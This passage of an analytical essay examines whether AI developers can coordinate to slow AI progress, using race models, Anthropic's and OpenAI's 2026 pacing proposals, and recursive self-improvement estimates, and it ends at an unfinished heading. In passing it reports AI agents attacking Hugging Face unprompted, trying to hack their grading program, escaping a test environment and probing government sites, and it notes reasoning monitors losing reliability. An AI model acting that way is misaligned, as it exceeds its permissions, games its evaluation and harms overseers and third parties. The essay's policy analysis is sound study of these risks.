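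The premise about rivals' intentions is weaker. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. People who would slow down if others did are not the determined rivals the argument describes. Every developer can also say that the others are worse, and they can't all be right. Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the chief executive of one.

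The best case for the value of leading is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in front, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

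Pressure of this kind is plausible, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If rivals are only months behind, no company has that long a lead. So on his own estimate, a lead can't replace an agreement. The argument is a fairly good explanation of why one company achieves little by stopping alone, but a poor reason not to try to stop or slow down together.

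### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1, because the racer wins most of the customers or the military advantage. If both race, each gets 2. Racing also endangers everyone, for example by making it more likely that an AI system escapes control. Let X be the expected loss each developer suffers from this danger if either or both race.

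| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1 − X, B gets 4 − X |
| **A races** | A gets 4 − X, B gets 1 − X | A gets 2 − X, B gets 2 − X |

If X is 0.5, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 3.5 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1.5 instead of 0.5 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.5 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

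If X is 2, A's best choice depends on B. When B is careful, A gets 2 by racing and 3 by being careful. When B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by being careful. It is now stable for both to be careful or for both to race, because neither developer gains by switching on its own. A does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is greater than 1/X, which is 50% when X is 2 and 25% when X is 4.

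A warning about AI's dangers can therefore help by itself, because mutual restraint becomes stable once developers believe that X is greater than 1. But two developers who are both convinced of the danger can still race because each expects the other to.

Inspection helps even when the danger is small. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other developer to join the race. A racer who is caught gets 2 − X instead of 4 − X. With X at 0.5, cheating on a careful rival stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 25%. Inspectors can therefore miss most cheats and still make an agreement hold, as long as they are quick. Acting quickly enough may be difficult if AI research speeds up so much that a few weeks of secret work is decisive.

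The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the second racer adds more than 1 to the expected loss, each developer does better by being careful even when its rival races. This assumption matters in a current dispute over whether AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports SURA, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever others do. His argument is persuasive if stopping does delay the disaster or make it less likely, but less so to someone who thinks a rival would cause the same disaster a few weeks later and that a careful company in the race might prevent it.

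### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and their colleague Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams developing AI choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also differ in their enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival wins safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

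Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ:

1. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its victory would then be worth about s − Δ to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it.
3. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than Δ/e.
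4. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Reducing hostility between developers can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the lead.

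Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, as does knowledge of capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
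| 5 | 80% | 83% |

If a team doesn't know how far ahead or behind it is, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, but the same cut can decide a race that everyone knows is close. Teams that know they are far ahead can be safer, but on average this doesn't make up for the added risk in close races.

This finding is awkward for developers who want to publish their progress so that others can hold them to a limit. But teams in the model can't make agreements, so the model leaves out the main benefit of openness, that rivals can check whether the others are keeping their word. The model suggests that it is better to share information about capabilities as part of an agreement than before one.

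### Anthropic's plan to pace the frontier

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. Amodei gave two reasons for it in his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked, and had tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

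He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices and training methods. This has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

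Part 2, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limits, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the blogger Michael Parekh.

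Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of AI and that each wait delays the next generation by the full 14 days, which adds up to a delay of 84 days. He compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The voluntary wait is therefore far too short for his aim, but the legal one might be long enough. Even that estimate is optimistic, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

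Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. Only the concern about authoritarian states has much to do with feasibility, and it counts against a pause by democracies alone. The other two are reasons not to want a pause even if every country kept to it.

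His third step also needs much of what a worldwide pause would need, including a way to check on China. A pause would be easier to check in some respects. If inspectors find a new frontier model, they know that someone has broken a ban on training one, but to enforce a waiting period they have to find out what researchers inside a company are using a model for. But a pause would be harder to negotiate because each side would be giving up more.

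### OpenAI's pauses and its proposed ceiling

OpenAI has stopped some of its work more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason, which was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules.

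On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. In one case agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

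These pauses count against the idea that competition leaves no developer free to stop. OpenAI stopped while its rivals were still working, and later described the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". But it stopped after its own accidents, and it alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to start again.

OpenAI proposed something more lasting on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a level of capability that none would pass until they could monitor AI better. Developers now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Pachocki expects these to become less reliable. One milestone he suggests for passing the agreed level is inventing a replacement for them.

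He would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, or word fragment. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm of their perplexity, where lower is better. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 since GPT-6. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to less than 2.3.

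Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Limits on computing power or spending become outdated as developers find more efficient ways to train, which gives limits based on perplexity an advantage. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, but is unsure that it is the right one.

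Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. A model that divides the passage into 30 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0, while one that divides it into 40 has a loss per token of 0.75 and appears far more capable. Developers could correct for this by measuring the loss per character. They would also need to test their models on the same text, which somebody would have to keep secret so that no company could train on it.

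Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more serious objection on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models have almost the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan thinks that if an agreement limited only pretraining, developers would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki also proposed using "other measurements", so Kaplan's objection is a reason to choose those carefully rather than abandon the idea.

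Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed common limits on 30 November, the day Amodei published Part 2. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The limits would also loosen as safety methods improve. The education writer Stephen Downes calls the statement a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". His criticism is about right if each company decides for itself when safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone other than the developers makes that decision.

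### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Donald Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

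All six companies signed the same text, which is more than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's plans have achieved. But the accord covers auditing and does not require anyone to slow down. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

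Trump had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, a few days earlier. Condon reports that they agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

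A hotline could help even though it doesn't limit what either country builds. A government that learns of serious accidents abroad may raise its estimate of X, and a prompt explanation could stop it from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack.

| Step | Legally binding? | What outsiders can check | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Safety practices and training, from inside the company | None in law, but evaluators can report incidents |
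| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay | No | How staff use new models, if evaluators see the records | None in law |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Little beyond what OpenAI discloses | None |
| OpenAI's proposed ceiling | No, it is only a proposal | Scores, if companies agree on a common test | None named |
| White House accord | No | What auditors and boards examine | None in law |
| American and Chinese talks | No known limits on development | Very little | None made public |

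A company that secretly broke a public promise might face claims that it had misled investors or customers. But the laws behind such claims punish deception, so a company could avoid them by openly dropping the promise.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many critics distrust leading AI companies' calls for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. 苏 reports that critics similarly accuse OpenAI of wanting common limits to gain time.

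The details of the two plans give some support to both suspicions. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both have to wait 60 days after training each new model, the leader stays three months ahead. If both have to stop at the same level of capability, the leader has to wait there while its rival catches up. A leader should therefore prefer a speed limit, and a follower a ceiling. Amodei, whose company was ahead by Karpf's account, emphasises a speed limit, and OpenAI proposes a ceiling.

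People can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, as the British mill owners who asked for factory inspectors did. A better test than motive is whether a company accepts restraint that hurts its business. OpenAI's pauses probably did, and Anthropic's six-week delay may have too. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced its measures, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

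Self-interest is a bigger problem when companies write the rules. They might choose safety tests that only the largest firms can afford, or a measure on which their own models score well. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and a badly designed limit could reduce that competition. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

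### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are often no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. There is good reason for this strictness, because rivals who agree to slow down a technology can harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution. They settled without admitting guilt.

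Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company can legally decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, or Congress can require all of them to. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements, with a regulator present to make sure that companies don't use it to fix prices or exclude newcomers.

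Competition law is therefore an obstacle to a private deal but not to a public rule. It also gives companies an excuse, because a chief executive can call for coordination, say correctly that the law makes it difficult, and carry on as before. One test of whether the call is sincere is whether the company supports a specific bill that would cost it money.

### What China changes

One objection to slowing down is that the United States could restrict its own companies but not their Chinese competitors, and would therefore lose its lead. Amodei takes this seriously, and wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

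Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If that is true, it is an argument for slowing down, because a country with a long lead can use some of that time to make AI safer and still be ahead. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the competitors, so a longer lead allows more safety. The objection to slowing down is much stronger if the lead is only a few months, but an agreement with China is also more valuable in that case.

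Export controls affect both parts of that fraction. They probably lengthen America's lead, but they may also make China more hostile. If the controls doubled both the lead and the hostility, the leader could take no more safety precautions than before. Amodei's combination of pressure and cooperation can work, but each makes the other harder.

Rivals can agree on limits without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited some nuclear weapons while they were enemies because each could check whether the other was complying. America and China could begin with a limit that is relatively easy to check, such as a ban on new training runs above a certain size in declared data centres. They could leave waiting periods inside companies until later. Neither country has publicly proposed this sequence.

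### Coordination or statements of intent?

Rivals coordinate when each holds back because the others do. By this standard, the events of 2026 were mostly statements of intent and some real restraint by individual companies. OpenAI paused after its own agents misbehaved, and no other company had promised to pause with it. The accord committed rivals to the same text, but that text covers auditing rather than slowing down. Each government remains free to build whatever it likes.

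Amodei's two waiting periods give a rough idea of how much coordination could add. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone, and proposes 60 to 90 days if the law makes everyone wait. Anthropic thinks the extra 46 to 76 days would be worth using for safety, but won't wait that long while its rivals can use the time to get ahead. Developers can therefore slow down somewhat on their own, but competition prevents most of the delay they would otherwise accept.

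If the leaders of these companies mean what they say about the danger, they are in the version of the game where X is large and mutual restraint would be stable. They then need to convince each other that they will keep to it. The public argument between Pachocki and Kaplan over how to measure capability is a small step toward that, because no one can enforce a limit that rivals measure differently. Embedded evaluators are a bigger step, especially if the same evaluators worked inside several companies and could compare those companies.

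The fourth premise of the steering argument remains unproven. There would be strong evidence for it if two rivals under the same limit each delayed training a model they could train, and outsiders confirmed both delays.

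## Whether AI progress can outrun the institutions that respond to it

Rivals need time to negotiate a limit on AI, and the limit still has to make sense when it takes effect. According to the runaway argument, they won't have that time, because AI is speeding up its own development. But AI could take over AI research and still advance slowly, if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Institutions could also be too slow even if people kept doing all the research.

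### When self-improvement accelerates

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces today's debate about recursive self-improvement to him. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

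Good left open how much work each improvement would take. If a machine that is 10% better can only find a further improvement of 1%, the process soon dies out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses terms from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for the two possible outcomes. In a "foom", each improvement in AI software leads to a proportionally larger one, while in a "fizzle", each leads to a proportionally smaller one.

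Researchers express the difference as a number, r. Software quality here means how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips, and r is the number of times it doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research:

1. One doubling of quality takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r).
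2. The next doubling of quality therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did.
3. The AI researchers now run on software that is twice as good, so they work twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
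|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 20 months | 5 years | 512 years |

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. When r is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so the total time never exceeds about 20 months, however many doublings there are. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

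Acceleration alone doesn't make AI a runaway process, since people might still switch the computers off, but it would leave them little time to decide. In the r = 2 case, software becomes 32 times better in the first 17 months and another 32 times better in the next three. A legislature that began work after the first 32-fold improvement would probably still be holding hearings when the second was complete.

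### What would break the model

No real process doubles infinitely many times in 20 months, so the r = 2 case has to fail at some point. It matters whether it fails after two doublings or ten.

Chips are one limit, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so that research output is √(labour × computing). When software quality doubles, AI does twice as much labour on the same chips, but output rises by only 41%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last. If r is 2, each doubling still takes six months, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 2.

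In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software that is twice as good also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, the original formula applies again. This is a good reply for experiments that researchers can shrink, but some problems appear only in a full-sized training run. Such a run can take months, while in the r = 2 case the seventh doubling would have to take about three weeks.

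Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speed of AI progress. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR applies this reasoning to AI companies' claims about code. If programmers used to spend half their time on other work that the code requires, instant coding could at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

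A legally required wait between generations of AI, like the one Amodei proposes, would have a similar effect, because each generation would take at least as long as the wait.

### What is known about r

Researchers can't yet tell whether r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates range from below 1 to above it. To estimate r, researchers have to compare the effort put into AI software with the resulting improvement, and they can measure neither well. Companies keep their staff numbers and experiments secret, and an improvement that saves computing power in one task may do little for another.

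Davidson also co-wrote a sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, all the doublings fit into 15 months when r is 3.6, and into about four and a half years when r is 1.2. When r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last. After allowing for limits on how good software can get, the paper gives about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are informed guesses, and a different reading of the same poor data could change them a great deal.

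### How much AI research AI already does

The model assumes that AI does all the research, which isn't yet true at any company that publishes figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's role on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. None of the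 work had reached level 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The trend is probably real, but the numbers may exaggerate it. A task that moves from just below level 4 to just above it counts as a complete change, even if staff barely notice. Claude also rated its own importance. And a quarter of the tasks may contribute much more or less than a quarter of the progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes two experiments with Claude. In one, models try to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In the other, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and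 the best possible one in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

Claude is worse at choosing what to work on than at any other part of research. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which was shown how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the AI, because Anthropic picked moments when a person had chosen badly. But the improvement over five months is evidence that research judgement is not a permanent barrier.

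### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR studied whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

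The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models are. Many of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

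METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. Outsiders can't check this guess, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. An earlier acceleration also suggests another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration of 90% to April 2024, when AI did little AI research, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* connects that acceleration with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Another new training method could have contributed this time, and METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

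In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Suppose that better software and more training computing each used to add one unit of progress a year. If computing still adds one, software has to add three to double the total from two to four. Researchers also need computing to run experiments, so if labour and computing matter equally, tripling research output without more computing takes nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be about ten times as fast.

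Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers about five times faster would double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported, which implies a figure nearer 40. Staff now report an increase of about twelvefold, which fits Cotra's estimate, but 凤凰网's *AI加速自身发展，研究称Anthropic模型改进速度近乎翻倍* (2026) notes METR's warning that these reports are unreliable. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down.

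None of these figures measures r, because the model assumes fixed hardware and no human researchers, while Anthropic has a growing supply of chips and people who still direct the work. The company's share prospectus, as quoted by EconoTimes, describes successive generations of Claude as a "closed loop". But by the company's own ratings, people still supervise every kind of task, so the loop is not yet closed.

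Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Six months of data from one company can't support much confidence in these dates. But forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

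### A hundredfold growth during one law

AI can outrun a legislature without an intelligence explosion. Any quantity that doubles every nine months grows about 100-fold in five years (6.7 doublings).

The supply of AI computing power grows at about that rate. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips suit the task. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) covers the year to mid-2026 and forecasts that this pace will slow.

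The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by law. The table compares the Act's schedule with a quantity that doubles every nine months.

| Date | Step | Growth since April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 1 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 12 times |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 22 times |
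| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 55 times |
| August 2026 | Commission gains power to fine those developers | 138 times |
| December 2027 | Latest start the Commission proposed in 2025 for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring | 474 times |

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and had no rules designed for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still negotiating the act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were able to add such rules before passing it. The timing was lucky, because if ChatGPT had appeared in 2025, the European Union would have had to amend a law that was only just taking effect.

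The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but lawmakers let the Commission change that number without a new law. A duty to report serious incidents hardly needs updating as computing power grows. A 100-fold increase in computing power also doesn't make AI 100 times as capable or as dangerous. Legislatures therefore struggle most when a law depends on a fixed list of uses or a fixed measure of size, or when a new kind of danger appears that no existing duty covers.

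The shortest of the historical lags between a harm and its remedy was the five years New York took with its overhead wires. At the current rate, a quantity that doubles every nine months would grow 100-fold in that time. Societies can reduce this growth by responding sooner or by slowing the technology. If lawmakers took 18 months rather than five years, the quantity would grow only fourfold. If they still took five years but each doubling took 18 months, it would grow tenfold.

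Companies that monitor themselves face a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If progress has doubled in speed, those weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks used to. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now also crossed a higher threshold, for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company told investors it "may imminently meet".

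### A century of change in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse extended the argument from AI to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They asked readers to imagine all the past century's scientific and technological developments happening in ten years, while people and institutions reacted no faster than they actually did. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed Kennedy would have had about 31 hours. Diplomats took 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they had needed as long in the faster world, they would have finished after 230 years' worth of technological progress.

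MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade could well begin within the next few years. Their argument does not need r to be above 1:

1. Technological progress depends on how much research the world does.
2. The amount of research that people do grows by about 4% or 5% a year.
3. The amount that AI can do grows more than 25-fold a year, as chips multiply and software improves.
4. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research will therefore grow far faster than before, even if AI's growth slows considerably.
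5. That would be enough to compress a century of progress into a decade, even though each discovery is harder than the last.

Human research grows far more slowly. At 4% a year, it would need 82 years to grow 25-fold. The weaker step in the argument is from more research to more technology. AI can propose a million drugs in a week, but people still have to take them for months before anyone knows which are safe. Technological progress in the century from 1925 also depended on factories, power lines and millions of trained workers. AI might therefore speed up progress tenfold in mathematics and software but only twofold in medicine. That would still be hard to manage, because cyberattacks depend on software, while defending a hospital against them also depends on its staff.

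MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several "grand challenges" that could arrive close together, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI takeover, dictators who no longer need human soldiers, and questions about the rights of digital minds. They argue that we can't leave all of these to superintelligent advisers, because some of the challenges will arrive before the advisers do, and some opportunities will have passed by then. For example, countries may agree to share power or resources while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the eventual winner has little reason to agree afterwards. This is a good argument for settling some questions early, and it holds even if a century of progress takes 30 years rather than ten.

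### LeCun's doubts

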